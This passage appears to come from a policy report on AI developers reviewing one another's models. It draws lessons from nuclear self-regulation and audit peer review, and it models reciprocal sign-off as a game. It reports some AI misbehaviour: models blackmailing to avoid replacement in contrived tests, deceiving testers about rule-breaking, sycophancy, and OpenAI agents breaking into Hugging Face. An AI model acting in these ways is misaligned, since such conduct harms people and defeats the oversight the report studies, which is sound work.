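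A presidential commission urged the industry to set and police its own standards. The electricity companies had already decided to do so, and in December 1979 they opened the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta. Every company with a nuclear plant joined.

Roughly every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for about two weeks. The team combines INPO's permanent staff with operators and engineers on loan from other companies, and INPO decides who goes. The visitors read documents and watch control-room crews and maintenance workers do their jobs. The borrowed engineers also take ideas back to their own companies.

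INPO grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5 and presents the result to the company's chief executive. It does not publish the grades, but the chief executives learn at a private annual meeting how one another's plants have done. The companies also jointly own an insurer that covers damage to their plants. The insurer requires INPO membership and considers the grades when setting premiums.

The fullest study of the system's early years is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which draws on interviews and documents from inside the industry. Rees argues that the companies learned from Three Mile Island that the public and the government would judge all of them by the worst one. A badly run plant threatened every other plant, so the other companies had a strong reason to press its owner to improve. They could do this at the annual meeting, because few chief executives wanted a poor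 grade in front of the people whose opinion they valued most.

American law also gives each company a direct financial interest in how carefully the others work, which few industries have. If an accident costs more than the plant's liability insurance covers, the operators of all the other reactors must contribute. The maximum contribution is now more than $150 million per reactor. During INPO's first years, most of these companies also had local monopolies, so they gained little from another company's trouble and could share what they knew with little risk.

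Rees did not think that embarrassment in front of colleagues was enough. His most telling case is Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant that INPO had criticised for years without getting its owner to change. On 31 March 1987 the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board of directors, and the company's two most senior executives left early in 1988. INPO's criticism became much harder to ignore once the NRC had acted.

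The industry's record did improve. In 1980 a typical American reactor had several unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by 2000 most had one or none. Rees's account makes it plausible that INPO contributed, but every American plant belonged to INPO, so there were no non-members to compare them with. Over the same period the NRC tightened its rules, operators improved their training and equipment, and companies had commercial reasons to keep their reactors running. The absence of another meltdown is even weaker evidence of INPO's effect, since meltdowns are rare under any system.

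### The hole in the reactor head at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse were repairing one of the metal tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel when the tube unexpectedly moved. They found a hole beside it about the size of an American football. Water containing boric acid had leaked through a crack in the tube and eaten through the lid, which was more than 15 centimetres thick. Only a stainless-steel lining less than a centimetre thick was holding back the reactor's high-pressure water, and the lining had begun to bulge. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water rapidly and depended on its emergency systems.

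The corrosion had been going on for several years, and there had been signs of it. Workers had found rust-coloured boric acid on the lid during the refuelling shutdown in 2000 but had not removed all of it. By late 2001, filters in the building's radiation monitors, which normally lasted about a month, were clogging with rust every day or two.

INPO's regular evaluations had not exposed the problem. The evaluations are confidential, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a team missed the signs, saw them and accepted the plant's explanation, or raised them without effect. Each would point to a different weakness in the system.

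The NRC did no better for most of that time, although it had inspectors permanently at the plant. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the NRC should have identified or prevented the corrosion and had regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer. After dangerous cracks turned up at a plant in South Carolina, the NRC had asked plants like Davis-Besse to inspect these tubes by the end of 2001. The owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until its next refuelling in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant, then agreed to let it run until 16 February. The NRC's inspector general found that the wish to spare the company expense strongly influenced this decision.

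FirstEnergy also misled the NRC about how thoroughly it had inspected the lid, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. A reviewer who relied on the company's account would have been misled too, as would a doctor who relied on Shipman's.

Davis-Besse shows a limit to Rees's argument without refuting it. The other companies had as much to lose from an accident there as ever, and they would surely have wanted to know about the hole. Their shared interest gave reviewers a reason to speak up about what they found, but it did not lead anyone to inspect the top of the reactor vessel. The hole was found because a regulator demanded that the company look at particular pieces of metal.

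One failure is not enough to tell how often INPO misses serious problems, because nobody outside the industry knows how many it has caught. The case does show that two organisations with different motives will not necessarily make up for each other's mistakes. INPO and the NRC were legally and financially independent of each other, but both seem to have missed the same evidence for years. Afterwards, INPO told every plant to study the case and examine its own attitude to safety.

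### Which differences matter

The table compares the two systems. The audit column describes peer review before 2002.

| | Auditors | Nuclear operators |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of one member's failure on the others | Damages the profession's reputation but frees clients for rivals | Risks new rules, public opposition and a share of the damages |
| Who picks the reviewers | Usually the reviewed firm | INPO |
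| Who does the review | Usually staff from one other firm | Permanent staff and people on loan from several companies |
| Result | Favourable, modified or adverse opinion | Grade from 1 to 5 |
| Who sees it | Anyone | Chief executives and the insurer, but not the public |
| Public authority in reserve | The SEC, which spot-checked review files | The NRC, which can shut a plant |

The best evidence concerns who chooses the reviewer. Audit firms were much more likely to replace a reviewer who had given them a bad opinion. A set of reforms that included random assignment made Gujarat's pollution auditors more truthful. Any industry body can assign reviewers as INPO does, including the AI standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up. But assigning reviewers does not help them find what nobody shows them, as the Davis-Besse case illustrates.

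Reasonable evidence also supports keeping a public authority in reserve, though much of it comes from single cases, such as Peach Bottom, and from other industries, such as chemicals. After the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India, American chemical companies had a shared reputation to protect, as nuclear companies did after Three Mile Island. But the code they adopted, Responsible Care, at first had no outside checks and no penalties for members who ignored it. King and Lenox (2000) found that its members reduced their pollution more slowly than comparable companies that had not joined. Companies with worse records may have been keener to join, but the finding is still a reason not to rely on shared reputation alone.

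That makes shared exposure, which is central to Rees's explanation, the hardest factor to assess. It is a plausible reason for nuclear companies to be franker with one another than auditors were, since Andersen's rivals took over most of its clients. But the two industries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate its effect. Hilary and Lennox found that competitors were the harsher reviewers among audit firms, which complicates the idea that competition makes reviewers lenient.

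The case for permanent staff is mixed. Teams appointed by the AICPA gave less favorable opinions than other reviewers, which could mean they were less lenient, but there were only 14 such reviews. The PCAOB's full-time inspectors are more independent of the firms than peer reviewers were, but critics such as Palmrose, an accounting scholar whom Lennox and Pittman quote, feared the inspectors would know less about current practice. INPO's mix of permanent and borrowed staff may avoid some of this trade-off, but nobody has compared it with an all-permanent or all-borrowed team.

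A clear grade probably matters too, since clients responded to peer reviewers' opinions but not to PCAOB reports, which have no overall rating. But audit clients could switch firms, whereas the people who learn a nuclear plant's grade are mostly its owners, their colleagues and its insurer. It is unclear whether embarrassment and a higher insurance premium change a plant's behaviour as much as losing customers would.

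Lennox and Pittman found that clients learned less from an inspection when the law kept part of it secret. INPO's defenders reply that operators would be less frank with its teams if their words might appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. In 1992 a federal appeals court accepted a version of this argument when it allowed the NRC to withhold reports on plant incidents that INPO had supplied in confidence. The argument is reasonable but largely untested. INPO could help test it by releasing its evaluations of Davis-Besse from the late 1990s, which would also show how its teams judged the rust and the boric acid.

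## Cross-checks between AI developers so far

The companies that build the most advanced AI models have begun to let outsiders, occasionally including competitors, examine those models. No two rival developers are publicly known to have a mutual sign-off, in which each needs the other's approval before it trains or releases a model. A private agreement is possible but unlikely. In September 2026 Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, said his competitors had not accepted even a weaker plan to test one another's models before release, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*.

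Developers have made more progress with cross-testing, in which they test each other's models but cannot stop a release, and with outside evaluators of their own choosing. The table lists the main arrangements and proposals as of early December 2026.

| Arrangement | Who checks | What they see | Who chooses and pays the checkers | What becomes public | Power to stop anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
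| Microsoft and OpenAI's joint safety board, from 2021 | The two companies together | Risk documents from their own teams | The two companies | Very little | Releases are supposed to wait for its review |
| OpenAI–Anthropic cross-testing, 2025 | Each company's researchers | The other's released models | Each company uses its own staff | Both sets of findings | None |
| OpenAI–Anthropic contract, discussed in 2026 | Each company | The other's released models | Each company | Unclear | None |
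| Musk's proposal, 2026 | Rival developers | Models about to be released | Each rival | Warnings about unresolved faults | None, but a warning could expose the developer to lawsuits |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI, planned | Accredited auditors, possibly also its own staff | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| White House accord, 2026 | Company staff and directors, and an outside auditor | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No legal force |
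| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Faculty, a British AI firm, is the first | Under discussion in autumn 2026 | Anthropic chooses; payment unclear | Disputed | None announced |
| OpenAI's assessors, November 2026 | Four outside organisations | Models, code, data and internal records, depending on the task | OpenAI chooses; payment unclear | Reports | None announced |
| OpenAI's capability thresholds, proposed in November 2026 | No reviewer named | Evidence of sufficient safeguards | Unclear | Unclear | Enforcement left open |

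### The joint board at Microsoft and OpenAI

The closest arrangement to a second signature is between two partners, Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft has backed OpenAI since 2019, and in 2021 they set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. Microsoft (2023) described the process in a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit. The companies agreed which capability levels would trigger a review. Their teams then documented for the board how they had identified, measured and managed a model's risks, including the results of outside tests where appropriate. The board reviewed several models this way, including GPT-4, and Microsoft separately reviewed the products it built on them.

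The board combined knowledge from OpenAI and Microsoft, but both stood to gain from a release. Microsoft sells products built on OpenAI's models and owns roughly 27% of the company, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026). The board also worked from documents that the companies' own teams had written.

The board's best-documented failure was a missed review in 2022, when Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without their knowledge. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* relays a New Yorker investigation, which found that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without the board's clearance. When a former OpenAI employee described the test to The New York Times in 2024, Microsoft first denied that it had used GPT-4, then acknowledged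 that Bing had used an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

Citibank's software held a payment until the approvers released it. Microsoft already had the model and a search engine to run it on, so only its staff's respect for the rule could prevent deployment without approval. A developer that wants a second signature to be binding could ensure that the first signer can't carry out the final technical step, such as switching on public access.

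*The Optimist* (2025), the journalist Keach Hagey's biography of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, describes a meeting in late 2022 at which Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, asked for proof and found that the joint board had approved only one. On another occasion, Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that OpenAI's lawyers thought a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need the joint board's review. Murati asked the head of the legal team, who could not understand where Altman had got that impression.

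Some of the people behind these accounts helped remove Altman in November 2023, before he returned, and they had reasons to present him unfavourably. Microsoft, which confirmed the Indian test, had no such reason. Toner's experience suggests that sending a joint board's decisions directly to the directors of both companies would be an easy safeguard.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

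In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's models. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reported that they wanted to find problems each company's own tests might have missed. Both published their findings on 27 August. OpenAI called this the "first major cross-lab exercise in safety and alignment testing", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up For Research On Hallucinations, Jailbreaking*. Alignment means whether a model does what its developers intend.

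Each company gave the other access to its models through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software send questions to a model and receive its answers. The testers could see how a model behaved but could not inspect its training data or internal workings. Both companies relaxed some of the filters around their models to keep them from interrupting the tests.

Anthropic compared OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini with its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In many of the tests, an AI system played the user and simulated the environment over a long exchange, looking for signs that the model would do harm. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help with simulated misuse, such as planning a terrorist attack, sometimes after a flimsy excuse. In most of the tests, o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. All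 the models sometimes tried to blackmail someone to avoid being replaced when they had a strong incentive to do so in contrived situations.

OpenAI tested the two Claude models alongside the same four of its own. The Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They did worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. When asked factual questions without web search, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's models answered more often but gave more wrong answers.

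Mint reports that Anthropic's models were more likely to deceive testers by denying that they had broken rules, while OpenAI's were more likely to help with dangerous requests. AiNews' *OpenAI and Anthropic Share Models for Joint AI Safety Testing* reports that both companies' models also showed sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when this reinforces harmful behaviour.

Both companies published some results that were unflattering to themselves, which makes it harder to dismiss the exercise as marketing. A competitor's tests are also useful because the developer has probably not trained its model to pass them, and they may cover faults that the developer's own tests miss.

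Nobody planted faults in the models, so there is no way to calculate what share of the real problems either company found. The companies might also disagree about what counts as a problem. A model that refuses 70% of factual questions looks cautious to one developer and unhelpful to another, and exchanging test results cannot settle which developer is right.

All the models were already on the market, so neither company had to decide whether to delay a launch. The exercise shows that rivals can criticise each other in public when no release depends on it, but it leaves open whether they would be as frank if a bad result could cost the other company months of sales and lead it to respond in kind.

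Each company also depended on the other for access. Around the time of the exercise, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude because it believed OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of use. It said that access for safety tests would continue.

### The contract of 2026

The two companies later discussed a legally binding agreement to keep testing each other's models. Press reports from September 2026 disagree about whether the talks were continuing. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Mint and Rai, 2026) described negotiations still in progress, whereas Ehsan repeated a podcast's summary that the companies had abandoned the deal for unknown reasons.

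All of these reports go back to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, which supports neither version. Its headline puts the near-deal in the past, and its opening dates the idea to "the recent past", before that summer's security incidents at OpenAI. According to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *Information：OpenAI與Anthropic擬相互壓力測試 找出模型潛在漏洞*, The Information's source said the companies and their lawyers had discussed the agreement earlier in 2026. It was unclear whether they had concluded it, and neither company commented.

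Under the proposed terms, each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models but not to unreleased ones. Both promised not to keep the other's data from the tests. The promise addresses the risk of distillation, in which a competitor uses a model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. Ehsan points out that anyone who can query a model can collect the answers needed for this. But deleting the data could make it harder to prove a fault that the other company disputes, or to check later whether that company has fixed it.

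A contract would make it harder for either developer to withdraw access after an unwelcome finding. Even with a contract, the cross-check would not have been a second signature, because customers would already have had access to each model.

### Musk's plan for tests before release

Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* that in July 2026 Musk suggested the leading companies hold a call about safety every few weeks and review one another's most advanced models before release. The government would step in only as a last resort. At a conference in Los Angeles in September, he proposed more specifically that xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies each run their own tests on the others' forthcoming models.

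The testers would have early API access and could warn the public about faults the developer had not fixed, according to Infobae's *Elon Musk destaca a Anthropic frente a OpenAI* (2026). They could not block the release. Musk expects the threat of civil or criminal liability to deter a company from launching a model after a rival's warning, because the company would have trouble claiming ignorance if the model then caused harm.

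In the earlier model of a signer's choices, Musk's plan raises the developer's expected loss from ignoring a defect. But Ehsan notes that if the plan is voluntary, a company that lets rivals test its models creates a written record that plaintiffs can use against it, while one that stays out does not. The liability that pushes developers to act on warnings therefore also discourages them from inviting warnings. A rule that applied to all developers would remove the advantage of staying out.

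Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months", according to Ehsan. His endorsement does not commit Microsoft to opening its models to anyone.

### A standards body run by the industry

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have worked on plans for an intermediary body. On 15 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies intended to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, where "frontier AI" means the most capable models of the day.

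The companies had first wanted a federal role. In July, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed a body backed by the American government, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (2026), a detailed Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, the White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly objected. The summary adds that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

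The Authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, accredit independent auditors, and define what the companies' existing voluntary promises require in practice. The planners had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. A federal office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, already does some of this testing, but some planners thought the Center had too few resources.

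*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the planned body is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokers fund and which writes and enforces rules for them. But FINRA works under the Securities and Exchange Commission and can fine its members or expel them from the business. Without a public authority above it, the AI body would look more like the accountants' peer review programme, whose outside board lost its influence when the profession refused to pay for an investigation.

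The planners were considering several people for senior posts but had not yet approached all of them. One candidate for scientific adviser was Beth Barnes, who founded METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. METR is also an obvious candidate for accreditation, so as adviser Barnes would have to stay out of decisions about it.

Membership was also undecided. The planners did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models, which anyone can download, in the first round of evaluations. Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination and argues that each company should answer for the safety of its own products. Some people in the industry fear that the Authority could shut smaller competitors out of setting the rules. Others worry that companies are creating a new organisation to look responsive.

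### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police" AI development. It is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

Under the accord, each company's staff maintain safety controls, a board committee oversees them, and an independent auditor assesses whether the controls work. The committee could delay a release, because directors have authority over their own company, but they also answer to shareholders who may want the product on sale. An outside auditor would have less reason to favour a release, but the accord gives no details of the auditor's powers.

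The document is only a page long. According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures, but it contains nothing about how the evaluations should work. A company could therefore meet its terms with a month-long examination of its internal records, or with a short review of documents it had selected, which would be independent in name only, like the review of the Florida bridge.

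Even so, the accord has had some effect. When OpenAI announced agreements with outside assessors in November, it cited its commitments under the accord as one reason. But OpenAI had promised to admit outside evaluators before the accord existed, so the accord may only have sped up its existing plans.

### Evaluators with a desk and a badge

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. He proposed that developers admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, they would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow.

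An evaluator who stays for months can watch how a company responds to a problem, while a visitor mostly sees what the company decides to show. But the company still chooses whom to admit. Anthropic picked Faculty as its first embedded evaluator, and Faculty belongs to Accenture, a consulting firm that also has a commercial partnership with Anthropic.

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI had privately sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish. On 5 October, both companies were still asking for strict editorial control. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

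Anthropic disputed that this described all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new ones. If Faculty, its first embedded evaluator, counts as new, Anthropic could withhold approval of Faculty's report. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve whole reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it has made major redactions.

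Both companies are legitimately worried about trade secrets. Details of how a company trained a model may be worth billions to a competitor, and an evaluator could carry them to the next client. But those details can be essential to judging whether the model is safe. An outside reader cannot tell whether a blacked-out paragraph protects a training method or conceals a danger.

The negotiators also discussed having company employees observe the evaluators at work, which could discourage staff from speaking openly. They considered barring evaluators from working at two companies at once, which would protect secrets but make it harder to notice when one company's practices are unusually poor. Such a comparison helped in Hyde, where Linda Reynolds became suspicious of Shipman partly because she had worked at another practice.

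More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter setting out minimum conditions for this work. They called for evaluators to control their findings, have broad access and be protected from retaliation. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that the audits remain voluntary and under company control until companies make firm commitments public.

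### What happened in the Hugging Face investigation

One investigation has already shown these pressures in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI let the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigate the agents' behaviour.

The researchers had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the data, and OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. If they had accepted the first set, their report would have lacked evidence they later thought they needed. To get the fuller set, they needed to know what the records should contain and have enough time on site to ask again.

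OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings, said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and praised the access they eventually received.

They also made the unusual admission that, while drafting, editing and redacting the report, they had considered the risk that a harsh one might deter developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents. Their motive may have been the public interest in future investigations, which can justify some restraint in the current one. Whatever the motive, the reader gets a gentler report, and the prospect of losing access can influence evaluators even when they are not paid.

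### OpenAI's four assessors

In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for what it called a first phase of assessments. California had just sued the company, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents involving a loss of control, as reported in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Depending on the task, the assessors may see source code, training and test data, monitoring systems, technical documents, and saved versions of a model from different stages of training. They may also talk to the researchers and engineers responsible. This is far more access than OpenAI and Anthropic had to each other's models in 2025.

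Each organisation has a different job:

- Apollo Research examines whether selected models, some of them unreleased, could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. It has access to training data, to behaviour that OpenAI's systems have flagged and to records of how the company intervened.
- METR conducts two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, centred on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results.
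- Transluce studies the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training and looks for gaps in them.
- Goodfire analyses models during training to help find and correct faults.

Transluce's task may be the most useful for catching errors that OpenAI's staff are likely to repeat, because Transluce looks for what their tests leave out. Apollo has access to intervention records, which could show whether staff acted on the warnings they received.

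Goodfire's role is more like a consultant's. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish its findings. A firm that helps to correct a model should not be the only one to judge whether the correction worked. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, has also invested in Goodfire, so it has a small financial interest in one of OpenAI's assessors.

OpenAI chose all four. METR has said it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. Unlike the auditors in Gujarat, METR therefore does not depend on a fee, but it still needs an invitation to do the work. Using several organisations helps a little, because OpenAI would find it harder to quietly drop all of them than to drop one.

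OpenAI has promised reports and longer embedded assignments later. It has not announced that any assessor can delay training or a release. If METR found during a training run that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate, OpenAI would decide for itself whether to continue.

### Thresholds for further scaling

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published the company's latest proposal on that decision, *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI should exceed human abilities, which developers could raise as safety techniques and human capabilities improve. They also proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can monitor what a model is doing.

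Such a demonstration would amount to a safety case, the kind of document that failed to protect the Nimrod. Altman had already said in September that "interventions like safety cases and monitoring have significant costs" but were worthwhile. That month OpenAI also called for international standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Common definitions would make it easier to compare developers' safety cases. Someone would still have to review each one, and the November proposal does not name a reviewer.

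The case for common thresholds is partly commercial. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September to work on safety. It says the pause put it at a disadvantage, and that it did not know whether other developers followed comparable standards. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks, which it said was unrelated to any safety incident. Each company decided on its own to slow down, and neither needed a rival's permission to speed up again.

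To locate the thresholds, OpenAI favours perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage in pieces called tokens, usually words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If the tokens that actually come next had probabilities p₁ to p_N, then:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N)

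Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) describes an essay of 22 November by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. He called on developers to agree on measures of progress and on the improvements in monitoring needed before each threshold.

Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. One reason is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each giving it a probability of e⁻⁶⁰⁰. If one divides the passage into 300 tokens, its perplexity is e², or about 7.4. If the other divides it into 240, its perplexity is e²·⁵, or about 12.2, so it looks much weaker. Developers could solve this by averaging over characters instead of tokens, but they would still have to agree on a passage that none of the models had seen in training.

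Pachocki accepts that perplexity also misses gains from techniques such as letting a model reason step by step before it answers. A developer could use such techniques to make a model considerably more capable without crossing a threshold defined by perplexity alone. The other evaluations would have to detect the change, and OpenAI has not specified them.

OpenAI has published its models' progress on the measure, which it regards as commercially sensitive. But InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that the figures come from OpenAI's internal code and that outsiders cannot verify them. An assessor with access to saved versions of the models could run the same hidden passage through each company's systems and publish the results, which would give developers a shared measurement. The developers would still need to agree on who could tell them to stop.

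## How far reciprocal signing would affect AI developers

No rival AI developers are known to have tried mutual sign-off, so any forecast of how it would work has to be inferred from the experience of doctors, auditors and other second signers. But researchers have measured how often different AI models make the same mistakes, and officials and lawyers have begun to say how far competitors may cooperate.

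### Pressures to approve

There are few leading developers, and they will deal with one another repeatedly. Musk's proposed group for cross-testing had only eight or nine members. A developer that refused to approve a rival's model in March might need that rival's approval in June. The Hyde doctors were in the same position when they signed one another's cremation forms.

Staff also move between the companies, so a reviewer could easily be judging the work of former colleagues or a future employer. EFE's *Elon Musk llama a los gigantes de la IA a probar mutuamente* notes that Jacob Coxon, whose warnings on leaving Anthropic in September 2026 set off much of the recent debate, had also worked at OpenAI. Amodei left OpenAI to found Anthropic.

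Some companies would review models from developers they have invested in. Amazon builds AI models and also holds a stake in Anthropic. That stake added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. If Amazon refused to sign off on an Anthropic model, it would lower the value of its stake.

A public refusal to sign could hurt companies uninvolved with the model. On the first trading day after Amodei called for slower development, AI shares fell around the world. La Tercera reports that SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, closed down 10%. A developer that found a fault in a rival's model might therefore prefer to settle the matter privately. It would also know how much the rival wanted to release the model. In July 2026, senior staff at several developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not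 to unilaterally slow" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

A reviewer also sees only what the other company lets it see and hears only what that company's staff dare to say. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report that Formosa Deportiva reposted as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. If he is right about their fear, evaluators will learn less from them whatever the reason for the dismissals, and a competitor's reviewers would probably learn even less.

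### Reasons to expect something different

An AI developer might gain customers, staff and prestige from a rival's delay, whereas the Hyde doctors gained nothing when Shipman had to wait for a signature. The developer could therefore be tempted to refuse to sign off on a model that was safe enough. It could cite a real weakness as its reason, because every advanced model has some and developers disagree about which ones are serious. AI Central makes the related point that a company that helps to set a common threshold can influence when a competitor's model passes it.

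The apparent fairness of rival accountants' reviews offers only partial reassurance here, because those reviewers could not stop anyone from trading.

Another difference is that reviewers can publish what they find. Cremation destroyed evidence against Shipman, but outsiders can repeat some tests of an AI model once it is on sale. A developer that had approved a model with an obvious fault would look careless or complicit. That risk should discourage the most blatant leniency, but it helps less with faults that appear only in a company's internal use of a model or in records closed to outsiders.

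Developers may also suffer for one another's accidents, as nuclear operators do. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* reports that the US Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others over how they disclose and contain incidents with AI agents. The incidents it describes are mainly OpenAI's, so the other companies may be under investigation partly because of them. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the investigation may also concern the other companies' own incidents.

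How much a developer loses from a rival's accident probably depends on how serious the accident is. A leak of customers' pictures might send those customers to a competitor, as Andersen's collapse sent clients to other auditors. A catastrophe could bring severe regulation for every developer. If so, developers' common interest is strongest in preventing rare catastrophes and weakest in reporting the ordinary lapses that might warn of them.

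### Two developers who need each other's approval

Imagine two developers, Alder and Birch. In every round each has a new model ready, and neither can release it without the other's approval. The figures below are invented:

- Releasing on time is worth v = 100 to a developer, after allowing for the cost of its own accidents.
- A delay to the rival's release is worth g = 30.
- One model in 20 has a serious defect, so q = 0.05.
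- If the rival releases a defective model, the developer loses h = 200 on average, through new regulation and lost public confidence.
- The next round counts δ = 0.9 times as much as this one.

If both approve everything, each earns v − qh, or 90, per round. If both refuse everything, each earns g, or 30. Moving from mutual approval to mutual refusal therefore lowers each developer's payoff by 60 per round, starting with the next one. Over all future rounds, the loss adds up to 60δ/(1 − δ), or 540.

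Now Alder finds a serious defect in Birch's model. Refusing is worth g + h, or 230, to Alder at once, because it delays a rival and avoids the damage. But if Birch responds by refusing all of Alder's later models, Alder loses 540, so it signs. Mutual leniency is stable, even towards defects the reviewer has found, when:

g + h ≤ δ(v − qh − g)/(1 − δ)

In the earlier illustration of two colleagues, a signer who knew about a defect would still refuse to sign. Alder, however, approves despite knowing about a defect, because a blocked release would do far more harm than a lost favour. With the other figures unchanged, Alder would refuse only if h exceeded about 414, so a common interest in avoiding accidents must be large to outweigh the fear of retaliation.

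Obstruction can also be stable with the same numbers. If Alder expects Birch to refuse whatever happens, Alder would lose 30 by approving Birch's model and gain nothing in return. Both then keep refusing, although both would earn more if they both approved. Whether they settle into approving or refusing may depend on how the first few reviews go.

Leniency cannot last if g rises above δ(v − qh), which is 81 here, because a developer would then gain more by blocking even a sound model than it would lose to retaliation. A developer that has fallen behind is most likely to be in this position. If its own releases are worth only 40 and delaying the leader is worth 60, it would earn 30 per round from mutual approval and 60 from a standstill, so it would choose the standstill.

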